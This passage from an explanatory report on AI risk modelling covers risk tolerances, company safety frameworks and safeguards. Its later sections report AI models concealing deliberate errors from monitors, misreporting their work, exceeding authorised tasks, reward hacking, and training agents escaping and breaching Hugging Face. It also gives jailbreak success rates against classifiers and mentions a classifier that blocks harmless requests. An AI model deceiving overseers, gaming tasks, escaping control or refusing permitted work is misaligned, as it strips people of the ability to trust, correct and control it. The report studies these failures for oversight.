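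They compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first was the best available in October 2025, when leading models solved about 55 percent of Cybench and 12.5 percent of BountyBench. The second was a future system that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks.

| Attacker | Attack | Expected damage with late-2025 AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amateur | Phishing and altered invoices | Largest increase |
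| One to three criminals | Data theft with bought passwords | Increase |
| One to three criminals | Phishing for passwords to sell | Increase |
| Crime syndicate | Flooding a company's systems with traffic | Increase |
| Crime syndicate | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized firm | Increase |
| Crime syndicate | Ransomware against a large firm | Decrease |
| Leading cyber institution | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Increase |
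| Leading cyber institution | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Increase |
| Most capable states | Espionage | Decrease |

In some scenarios the increase came mainly from AI attracting more attackers, and in others from attacks becoming more likely to work or more damaging. More attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. AI also didn't consistently help amateurs more than professionals. If these models are right, a rule designed around one mechanism, such as help for amateurs, would miss part of the problem.

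The two decreases are odd, because a spy agency that found AI useless could stop using it. Murray and colleagues give two explanations. The estimators thought the AI of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which can lower an average even if nobody thinks AI reduces the damage. Suppose an attack has a 90 percent chance of costing $1 million and a 10 percent chance of costing $21 million, for an average of $3 million. An estimator who says AI raises the usual cost to $1.5 million but forgets the rare $21 million case unintentionally halves the average.

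Some of the study's other choices push the estimates up. It assumes that attackers have full use of the AI system, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't improve their own methods in response. Both assumptions are pessimistic, though the first was less so in 2025, when determined users could often get around safeguards. The study also leaves out entirely new kinds of attack, which pushes the estimates down, and its method tends to underestimate rare, very large losses. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and offer them for other experts to criticise.

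### Real experts and simulated ones

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios, the ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm. That scenario required each expert to make about 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary specialists, and one human expert looked for implausible results.

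The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100 percent, while a quantity has no upper limit. The experts may also have been unsure what an AI that solves very hard puzzles could do in a real attack.

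Experts who know that most colleagues disagree with them should usually give wider ranges. The researchers checked for this by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with how far that expert's best guesses were from the group average. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match, and averaged 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted their confidence at all. One expert gave a figure a third as large as the no-AI baseline, which the expert may have overlooked.

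On the ransomware scenario, where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The estimates are multiplied together, so if those for the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were all 70 percent lower, the total would be 97 percent lower (1 − 0.3³). The human experts expected AI to increase total risk much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than ten times as much. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable system, even though the researchers had told them it could do everything the weaker one could.

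Eight of the nine scenarios therefore depend on simulated experts, which gave much lower totals than people did in the only direct comparison. The human estimates could also be wrong, since experts and experienced forecasters overestimated both the novices' skill and how much AI would help them before the laboratory trial with novices. Simulated experts that learn to match human ones may only repeat the same mistakes.

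### Broad bands and Bayesian networks

Risk estimates can avoid spurious detail by using broad bands instead of exact figures. Wisakanto and colleagues, whose search for hazards starts from the properties of an AI system, use bands that each span orders of magnitude. Their ten-level matrix combines the severity of the harm, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with its likelihood. According to Murray and colleagues, the method multiplies three estimates to get the likelihood: the chance that the capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse leads to harm.

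An assessor who can't choose between 2 and 4 percent may still be sure that the answer isn't 0.01 percent, and a band can record that judgment without implying more precision. But bands can also hide a large change. Suppose the bands are $1–10 million and $10–100 million. In the invented example, AI raises the damage from $6.25 million to $18.4 million, which moves it up a band. If each success cost $100,000 instead, the damage would still nearly triple, from $3.1 million to $9.2 million, but it would stay in the same band. And because the third estimate covers every step between misuse and harm, a defender can't use it to tell which step to strengthen.

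Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, take nearly the opposite approach. They want to use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain and each arrow shows how one node affects another. A developer could use the network to track the probability of crossing a threshold and update it as evidence arrives, whereas companies mostly treat a threshold as either crossed or not.

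Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a new model writes phishing emails as well as an expert. Attacks succeed 10 percent of the time if it does and 4 percent if it doesn't, so the expected success rate is 5.8 percent. The model then passes a test that an expert-level model would pass 80 percent of the time and a weaker one 20 percent. The chance that it is expert-level rises to about 63 percent, and the expected success rate rises to about 7.8 percent. Every other node that depends on email quality changes too.

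The network can also combine opinion with data. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a number of past cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. If she puts an attack's chance of success at 40 percent and her opinion counts as 10 cases, her estimate is entered as 4 successes out of 10. If 14 of the next 20 real attacks succeed, the estimate becomes 18 out of 30, or 60 percent. Her original estimate has less effect on the result as more real attacks are recorded.

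Both research groups use Bayesian networks, though Murray and colleagues use a simplified one to combine their steps. They start with a particular attack and try to estimate its risk, while Jackson and colleagues start with the threshold and ask what would determine whether a model has crossed it. Those factors include the strength of defences, which the cyber study largely leaves out. One problem with Jackson and colleagues' networks is that a node that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. Another is that a standard network can't contain a loop, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

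### What the workshop of 22 experts left open

Members of both groups helped write the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, published in September 2026. It draws on a meeting of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The experts mostly favoured numerical models but didn't settle how to build one that a regulator could rely on.

Nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough. An estimate that covers nine kinds of cyberattack omits many others, so its total is probably a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can show that a developer has exceeded a limit, but not that it has stayed within one. The workshop paper therefore separates uses that need an upper bound, such as setting thresholds, from those that don't, such as deciding which defence to improve first. The claim that nobody can list all the outcomes is a stronger objection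 to the first kind of use.

**Dependence between steps.** Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which is hard to defend because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. But to account for dependence, experts would have to guess how each pair of inputs is related, and there are 10 pairs among five inputs and 45 among ten.

In the coin-tossing example, the average damage was $6.25 million when each step had its own coin. If all five steps instead depend on the criminals' skill, so that one toss sets them all at 30 percent or all at 70, the average rises to about $17 million, because the high probabilities now occur together. The average chance of success at each step is unchanged, but the estimate rises almost as much as it did when AI was added.

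Some shared causes affect every scenario. If developers fail to draw out a model's full ability, or the model hides it, all the test scores used in the risk models will be too low. Murray and colleagues leave this possibility out of their calculations, and expect that its probability would outweigh every other input if included. This is a serious omission for newer models, given how well GPT-6 Astra could conceal deliberate mistakes when told to.

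Expert estimates of risk are hard to get because few people know both AI and, say, virology. The workshop considered using good general forecasters instead, but some participants doubted that forecasters could judge the technical steps in an attack. Language models are cheap and can make thousands of estimates. However, they would be assessing the danger of systems like themselves, and a model might bias the estimates if it detected their purpose. Even if the estimates were accurate, officials might not accept a safety decision based on them.

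AI risk models are hard to validate because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Flood forecasters, by contrast, can compare their models with a long record of floods. The participants suggested checking parts of a model, for example by predicting the result of an uplift trial in advance. Developers could also vary each input to see which ones change the answer, and list their assumptions with the evidence for each. These checks would expose a badly built model, but a model could pass most of them and still be wrong.

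The participants came closer to agreement on using several models at once, as climate scientists do. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage but both show that protecting backups would prevent more of it than training staff would. That shared result would help a decision-maker, provided the models were really different. If they used the same benchmarks and the same nine experts, they could easily contain the same mistake.

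Most of the experts also preferred to revise a risk model after an important event, such as the release of a much stronger AI system or a new kind of attack, and not only on fixed dates. This would be demanding in practice. The cyber study's "current" AI was a year old when the workshop paper came out. The study also gives the same estimate for every AI model that can solve the hardest task the experts considered, however much those models differ.

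### Biological weapons and loss of control

Murray and colleagues think their method would also work for chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, because each involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. They have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. According to the workshop paper, no catalogue like MITRE ATT&CK exists for the other areas, so analysts would have to work out the steps themselves.

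Biology has some useful evidence. The lack of recent attacks with biological weapons puts a rough upper limit on the baseline risk. Luca Righetti of GovAI has estimated how much a given improvement in students' ability to make a virus would raise the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. Laboratory trials can estimate such improvements, but not yet very precisely. Suppose an attack had three steps like the tasks in the trial with novices, and a novice had a small chance of completing each. AI would then make the whole attack about 2.9 times as likely on the trial's central estimate (1.42³), and anywhere from 0.4 to 18 times as likely across its interval (0.74³ to 2.62³).

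The third step of the method cannot be carried out for loss of control, because there is no record of the same danger without AI. The number of attempts is also hard to define when the AI system itself is the attacker. An analyst could start from tests of how often a model misbehaves, but that rate can depend heavily on the model's instructions. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercises, more explicit instructions cut Astra's rate of attacks on outside targets about thirtyfold. A difference that large in one input would change the estimate of harm in proportion.

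### False precision and vague words

An official who reads that AI will cause $18.4 million of damage a year may forget that most of the inputs were guesses. Some participants in the workshop worried that a more detailed model makes this worse, because each added step looks like knowledge even if the evidence for it is poor. A company could also adjust a few uncertain inputs until the total fell below its limit, and an outsider might struggle to prove that the new figures were unreasonable.

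Murray and colleagues answer that a numerical estimate can turn out to be wrong, whereas a company can defend the word "significant" whatever happens. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses don't change, its builders have to explain why. One of their own models, for example, predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out many more attacks that both lock and steal a victim's data. The researchers expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice.

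Comparing risk estimates with yearly losses is a good way to check them for common crimes, but it is difficult. Victims often hide attacks, and attackers rarely report their failures. AI systems and criminals' methods also change at the same time, so it would be difficult to tell which AI model caused a rise in losses. A forecast with a wide enough range is also almost as hard to refute as a vague word. The check is much weaker for a catastrophe, because there are no yearly losses to compare with the estimate.

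Numerical estimates do have an advantage before any losses occur, because other people can check how they were made. Murray and colleagues could trace the strange result for espionage to the estimators' narrow ranges because every input was on record. If a panel had only reported that AI posed "no significant additional risk" in espionage, nobody could have found the mistake.

A company can also make a threshold more exact without building a full risk model. OpenAI's first framework proposed to treat a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity at key hacking tasks. The company later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could find no stated reason. Magic, a smaller developer, bases a threshold on a tenfold cut in the cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Such figures don't measure how much harm would follow, but they are specific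 enough for testers to dispute whether a model has reached them.

The guesses matter more for some decisions than for others. If each success in the invented example costs $2 million instead of $200,000, both totals should be ten times as high, but AI still nearly triples the damage, and the two easier steps still account for more of the increase than the extra attempts. A defender could act on those comparisons without knowing the true cost. A developer that had promised to keep the damage below $50 million a year would need a better estimate of the cost, because correcting this error would raise the total from $18.4 million to $184 million.

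## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides?

A developer with a perfect estimate of its model's risk would still have to decide whether that risk was too high. More research can't settle this, because two people who agree on the odds can disagree about which benefits justify the risk and who should bear it. In aviation and nuclear power, a public authority decides how much risk is acceptable and publishes it as a number. Frontier AI companies each decide for themselves, usually without setting a number.

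### Limits set by regulators

The FAA sets its limit at one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulation uses two thresholds for the risk of death to a member of the public. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that this risk is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 for each year a plant operates and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000.

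In the band between, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost far more than the reduction in risk is worth. Suppose each of a plant's 1,000 neighbours has a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying from an accident there each year. Over 30 years, that comes to 0.6 expected deaths. A filter that halves the risk would prevent 0.3 expected deaths, which is worth £600,000 if officials value preventing a death at £2 million. The operator would have to fit the filter if it cost £500,000, but not if it cost £50 million.

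With only a single limit, an operator just below 1 in 10,000 would have no reason to reduce risk further. ALARP requires the operator to make every reasonably cheap improvement, so the requirement grows as safety equipment gets cheaper. But to apply it, the operator has to know roughly how much risk each measure removes, and AI developers often don't.

These limits come from judgements about what people will put up with. Chauncey Starr, an engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered equal to the risks people normally accept in daily life. Regulators can also consult the public, as the US nuclear regulator did in the 1980s, or protect some groups more than others. For example, American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

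### Twelve frameworks without a probability

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published company frameworks on defining a risk tolerance. Meta scored highest at 22 percent, followed by OpenAI at 16 and xAI at 13. The other nine scored below 10.

Most of the companies describe a harm they want to prevent but don't say how likely they would allow it to be. xAI, for instance, specifies more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. To make this a risk tolerance, xAI would have to add a probability, such as no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance a year. Without a probability, a company that would accept a 1 in 10 chance could publish the same statement as one that would accept only 1 in a million.

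OpenAI has one framework for its legal duties and another for its own policy, and warns that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. How severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic can therefore depend on which document is used. Google DeepMind sets no explicit acceptance criteria for its misaligned-model thresholds because it considers those thresholds exploratory.

The companies scored even lower on how they choose a tolerance. Google DeepMind got 10 percent for seeking outside guidance because it refers to research and industry forums. Nearly all the others got zero. So the public can't see what level of risk these companies accept on its behalf, or how they chose it.

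### Proposals for setting a limit

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first decide how much risk it would accept, then use that limit to set its capability thresholds. For example, the limit might be that a model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. Under their proposal, the company would rely mainly on the thresholds for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to work out which safety measures are adequate.

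They expect a limit on risk to let a company spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm, and change its safeguards when better ones appear, which is harder if it has promised a particular safeguard. They also expect a limit to make it more likely that somebody acts when the estimated risk is too high, and harder for managers to decide, after seeing the estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along.

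However, estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable that Koessler and colleagues want the limit only to inform decisions, not to determine them. This gives up part of what they hoped to gain, because managers who may treat a limit as one consideration among several can still talk themselves into exceeding it. SaferAI's framework avoids this by making the tolerance binding, but then a bad estimate can lead a company to stop a safe model or approve a dangerous one. Koessler and colleagues also warn that any limit gives a company a reason to produce low estimates, and a binding one presumably gives it a stronger reason.

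A safety margin is one partial remedy. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign are expected to leave a margin for later gains in capability, tests that missed part of a model's ability, and safeguards that people get around. A company with a 1 percent tolerance might aim for 0.5 percent. Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks often leave out such a margin. They report that Raman and colleagues (2025), who have written guidance on applying risk thresholds, also want one. Raman and colleagues also propose thresholds for toxicity, deception, discrimination and socioeconomic harm, which most company frameworks don't cover. These thresholds would be harder to apply because the harms have no agreed unit of measurement.

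Whoever sets a risk limit has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with limits now, but consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set them. Other researchers have suggested asking the public or convening panels that represent different interests.

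### The argument that society has already set the limits

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI should meet existing safety limits. They are mainly concerned with AI in weapons, defence and critical infrastructure, where engineers have had to meet such limits since the Cold War. They say AI companies and safety organisations cite an arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify looser standards, and have taken over the public's decision about how much risk is acceptable.

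Khlaaf and West draw on Starr, who thought that a technologist's job in a democracy ends with estimating the risk, and that elected representatives and regulators should then decide whether to accept it. They also reject average human performance as a limit on acceptable risk, because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people do.

Khlaaf and West's argument is very strong when AI becomes part of a system that already has a limit on risk. If a language model helps to control an aircraft, passengers have no reason to accept more crashes because the faulty part was a language model. The argument is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which has no obvious counterpart to a flight-hour and no complete list of uses. Khlaaf and West would probably blame the developer for this. They complain that companies rarely specify what a model is for, and without that, nobody can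 show that it is safe enough.

Existing limits also cover different kinds of risk. Individual risk is one person's yearly chance of dying, while societal risk is the chance of a single event that kills many people. If a regulator applied the British upper limit of 1 in 10,000 to everyone on Earth, AI that caused about 800,000 separate deaths a year would just reach the limit, and so would a system with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing all eight billion people at once. Most people would consider the second danger much worse, so a limit for frontier AI would need to cover societal risk explicitly. Khlaaf and West are wary of this because Starr associated heavy reliance on societal risk with autocratic and military organisations, and thought democracies used a mixture of individual and societal risk. But someone who takes extinction risk more seriously than they do can still agree with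 them that AI companies shouldn't set the limit.

### Marginal risk

Many developers avoid the question of total risk by asking about marginal risk, which is how much risk a new model adds. The argument for this is that a sensible decision depends on what it would change. If a free model already explains how to make a certain poison, a company that holds back a similar model protects almost nobody.

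European transport regulators use a related principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. GAMAB allows no increase in risk, whereas an AI developer can use marginal risk to justify a small one. Small increases compound. Suppose a company releases any model that adds no more than 10 percent to the risk from its last one. After five releases the risk could be up to 61 percent higher than at the start (1.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 1.61), and after ten up to 159 percent higher, though no single step looked large. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

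A fixed baseline would expose the increase. If the company compared each model with the original one and allowed an increase of 25 percent, it would have to stop at the third release, when the total increase would reach about 33 percent (1.1<sup>3</sup> ≈ 1.33). OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021. But a fixed baseline becomes less useful for deciding whether to release a particular model, because it ignores what people can already get elsewhere.

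Marginal risk is even more misleading when several companies use one another as the baseline. Suppose five companies offer equally dangerous models. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change little, because the other four would remain, yet most of the danger would disappear if all five withdrew theirs. A company can use marginal risk to judge whether its own decision matters, but somebody also has to judge whether the total risk is tolerable.

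### When a competitor relaxes

Four of the leading developers have written this kind of comparison into their frameworks.

| Framework | What it allows |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The company may loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | The company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor reaches the same dangerous ability without equivalent ones |
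| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The company may cite a small increase in risk over competitors' models as a reason to deploy |
| Meta, as scored in 2025 | A model reaches the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" the harm |

Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, but that under its clause it would consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger in the world had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's clause required it to acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to regulate.

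If every developer kept to OpenAI's conditions, none could be the first to lower its safeguards. But if one developer has made no such promise, the others can lower theirs until they are only slightly better than the worst in the industry. Meta's wording doesn't require even that margin, because once another model enables the same harm, Meta's model no longer does so uniquely.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, has defended flexible thresholds, arguing that fixed ones could put careful companies at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is a real problem, but relaxing thresholds is only one response to it. OpenAI has proposed that all leading developers share the same thresholds, partly to keep cautious companies from losing out commercially, according to RBC-Ukraine.

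### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the promise to pause on its own. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

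The main reason was the collective action problem that GovAI describes, in which one careful company pauses and the others still build the same dangerous models. Another argument is that rigid promises distort risk assessment, because the staff who assess a model have a strong motive to find it safe if finding it dangerous automatically stops the business.

Critics can answer that every developer can say the same about its competitors, and if they all do, nobody stops. A year earlier, Khlaaf and West had similarly objected to companies citing national security and a race with China to justify weaker safety limits. A promise to pause is most useful when keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage, so a company that drops it because competitors are close removes it in the situation it was written for.

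The old pledge was weaker than it looked, because the same policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had none. OpenAI halted some of its training in September 2026, and says it did so despite the harm to its competitive position. In November, Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks. A leading company can evidently stop alone for some weeks, but that doesn't settle the argument, because the pledge could have required Anthropic to stop for much longer than either company has tried.

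### Could anyone have predicted the GPT-6.1 Astra decision?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users.

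An outsider who had seen these test results in advance and read OpenAI's framework could have guessed that deception and overreach would count against the model, but not how much of either OpenAI would tolerate. The framework sets thresholds for what a model can do, and a model that reaches one needs safeguards that leave the risks "sufficiently minimized". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had said in 2025 that it was very unclear what level of assurance against misalignment would be enough. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) notes that the revision added a category for models that conceal their capabilities, which is a different fault from misreporting finished work.

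An outsider who looked only at the framework's thresholds might well have expected more trouble over GPT-6 Astra than over its successor, GPT-6.1. Astra reached the framework's highest level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI prepared it for release with stronger safeguards. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1, and its stated reasons concerned the model's propensities, for which the framework has no comparable levels.

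Jain said safety and alignment decisions involve a "trade-off", which suggests that OpenAI weighed the model's faults against its usefulness. OpenAI hasn't published how it weighs the two. Jain also said the bar is particularly high for models released to users, but didn't say how much lower it is for models that only staff use.

The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a planned release for safety, and a company that followed only its published thresholds might have gone ahead. But managers who can stop a model by an unpublished standard can also approve one that way. OpenAI could make future decisions easier to predict by publishing the rates of deception and overreach for both models, which would at least show outsiders roughly what rates it considered acceptable.

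OpenAI's next framework may be better, since the company plans to involve outside organisations in the revision. However, The Next Web reports that in July OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team responsible for the old framework, so it is unclear who at the company now has the job of defending it.

### Adding different risks together

Even if a company sets a sensible limit for each risk, it still needs to know whether the total risk is acceptable. Suppose a model has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe in each of five areas. If the areas are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year is about 4.9 percent (1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>), which someone who would accept 1 percent might not accept. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers mostly judge each risk separately and either omit the total or only imply it.

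Older industries have several ways to combine risks, and these can give opposite answers. Suppose a new version of a model cuts the yearly chance of a biological catastrophe from 0.4 to 0.2 percent but raises the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack from 0.4 to 0.5 percent. Under the "globally at least equivalent" principle, a company may increase one risk if it reduces others by at least as much, so this version could pass. If the company sets a limit of 0.45 percent for each risk and rejects any model that exceeds either limit, the same version fails. Ziosi and colleagues list the choice between these approaches as unsettled, in particular whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

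This example also treats the two catastrophes as equally bad. An assessor could weight each one and add them up, but would then have to decide how many stolen bank accounts equal one death, and how either compares with unfair treatment by a government office or a gradual loss of trust in the news. The dangers may also share a cause. If one jailbreak defeats every safeguard, the chance of several disasters in the same year is much higher than it would be if the dangers were independent.

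The same problem arises across companies. SaferAI's risk budget divides one developer's tolerance among the risks that developer creates. If ten developers each keep to a 1 percent yearly limit and their risks are independent, the public faces a yearly risk of nearly 10 percent (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>). To keep the total at 1 percent, each developer would have to stay at about 0.1 percent, and that limit would have to fall every time another company joined them.

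## Can safeguards be relied on to reduce the risk?

A company that sets a limit on risk also has to know how much its safeguards reduce that risk. A mower maker can use a stopwatch to check that the blade stops within three seconds, but AI developers have no test that simple. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (June 2025), published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, described safeguards against severe risks as "nascent" and documented their known limitations. According to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the Forum's members were still working out how to test experimentally whether such safeguards work.

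### Design, guards and warnings

Safety engineers prefer safe design to guards, and guards to warnings. Ziosi and colleagues sort AI safeguards by whether they act on the training data, the model, the system around it or the wider ecosystem. The main AI safeguards fit the engineers' order of preference only roughly.

| Safeguard | Nearest place in the order | What can defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
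| Filtering training data | Safe design | Someone supplies the missing material |
| Removing knowledge after training | Safe design, if the knowledge is really gone | Someone trains it back in, or it was only hidden |
| Training behaviour | Between design and guard | The model meets a situation unlike its training, or someone tricks it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Guard | Attackers find something the filter misses |
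| Monitoring | Guard | The model hides what it is doing, or acts before anyone responds |
| Access limits | Guard | Someone steals the model or lies about who they are |
| Usage rules and warnings | Information | The user ignores them |

Trained behaviour is hard to classify as either a safe design or a safeguard. It is part of the model, as a safe design would be, but the model still has the dangerous ability and only tends not to use it.

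Warnings can help honest businesses that build on a model, though they do nothing to stop a terrorist. According to Business Standard, Microsoft advises these businesses to assume that someone could manipulate the model. They should therefore limit what an AI agent can do and require a person to approve sensitive actions.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The closest a developer can come to removing the hazard itself is to build a model that knows nothing about making weapons. A developer can filter the relevant documents out of the training data, or try to remove the knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. If either method works, nobody can trick the model into revealing the knowledge, because it doesn't have it.

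Filtering material out of training data protects people only until the model gets that material another way. A model with a search tool might find it, or a user could paste it into the conversation. Unlearning has a further problem because a model may stop giving an answer while retaining the information behind it. Testers who fail to get the answer can't easily tell whether the information has been removed or is still there.

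Both methods also remove knowledge that honest people need. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic's list of benign uses for its model Claude Fable 5 includes patching software, taking malware apart to study it and responding to attacks. A model that knew nothing about software flaws couldn't do any of this. Filtering therefore suits narrow subjects with few honest uses, such as how to make a particular nerve agent, much better than it suits hacking. It also can't remove a tendency to deceive, because that isn't a subject a developer can cut from the training data. The argument for both methods still rests more on reasoning like this than on any measured reduction in harm.

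### Training the model to behave

Trained behaviour is easier to measure. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI models, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without completing its task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rate of reward hacking across 25 scenarios was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

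This wide gap suggests that training matters a lot, though the models also differ in other ways. Even at 0.8 percent, an agent would cheat on about 8 of every 1,000 tasks like these.

To counter this habit, OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 call for staff and AI agents to clean up the training tasks, and for automated graders to penalise attempts to exploit them, The Indian Express reports. The graders shouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, however, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide its intentions and go on cheating.

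A model that has behaved well may misbehave when it is given a new kind of work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. When a limited number of staff used it, it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring before restoring limited access. It could fix the model this way because it still controlled who used it.

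### Filters and repeated attempts

Developers also run separate AI systems, called classifiers, that check users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic tested its classifiers on 10,000 jailbreak prompts, and Business Standard reports that the prompts' success rate fell from 86 to 4.4 percent.

That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 4.4 percent chance of succeeding, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.956<sup>50</sup>). If the company closed the account after five attempts, the chance would be about 20 percent. The filter is therefore much more useful with a limit on access, provided the attacker can't open another account.

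Real attempts to bypass safeguards aren't independent, because attackers learn from failure. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks, accepts that nobody can prevent jailbreaks completely, though developers can make them rarer and less harmful.

A stricter filter also blocks more honest users. SecurityBrief UK reports that Fable 5 has a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, so its classifiers sometimes block harmless requests that they can't clearly identify as safe. A test that counts only harmful answers would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. Scale AI's *Fortress* avoids this by pairing every harmful prompt with a similar benign one and scoring the model on both.

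### Monitoring and the power to stop

Filters are meant to block harmful requests and answers, and monitoring is meant to reveal what got through or what the model started doing on its own. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expanded its monitoring of tool use in August 2026. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (piece of text) it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern arising. In serious cases, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

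OpenAI has also built a way to enforce the pause. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes Control Room, a system that must authorise each research job's requests for model output. It can cut a job off within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If everyone meets these targets, the whole process should take about an hour at most.

An alert within an hour would have left time to act before the Hugging Face breach in July. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity from that incident with its new monitoring in place. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. In a real incident in September, monitoring took less than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached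 the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

The September result is better evidence than the replay. OpenAI had already studied the July attack when it ran the replay, and agents in a recording can't react to being watched. The models in both cases left visible traces, whereas Astra, when told to, could hide most of its deliberate errors from a monitor that read its reasoning. Classifiers that inspect internal activity may help, because they don't depend entirely on what the model writes.

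A faster agent could also do its damage within the hour. Control Room blocks further model output, but the underlying research process may keep running. Any program the agent had already started on someone else's computer would presumably keep running too. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent results for the system, and no figures on how many false alerts have led to a stop. Staff who have to halt harmless work several times a day may start dismissing alerts too quickly.

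### OpenAI's four layers

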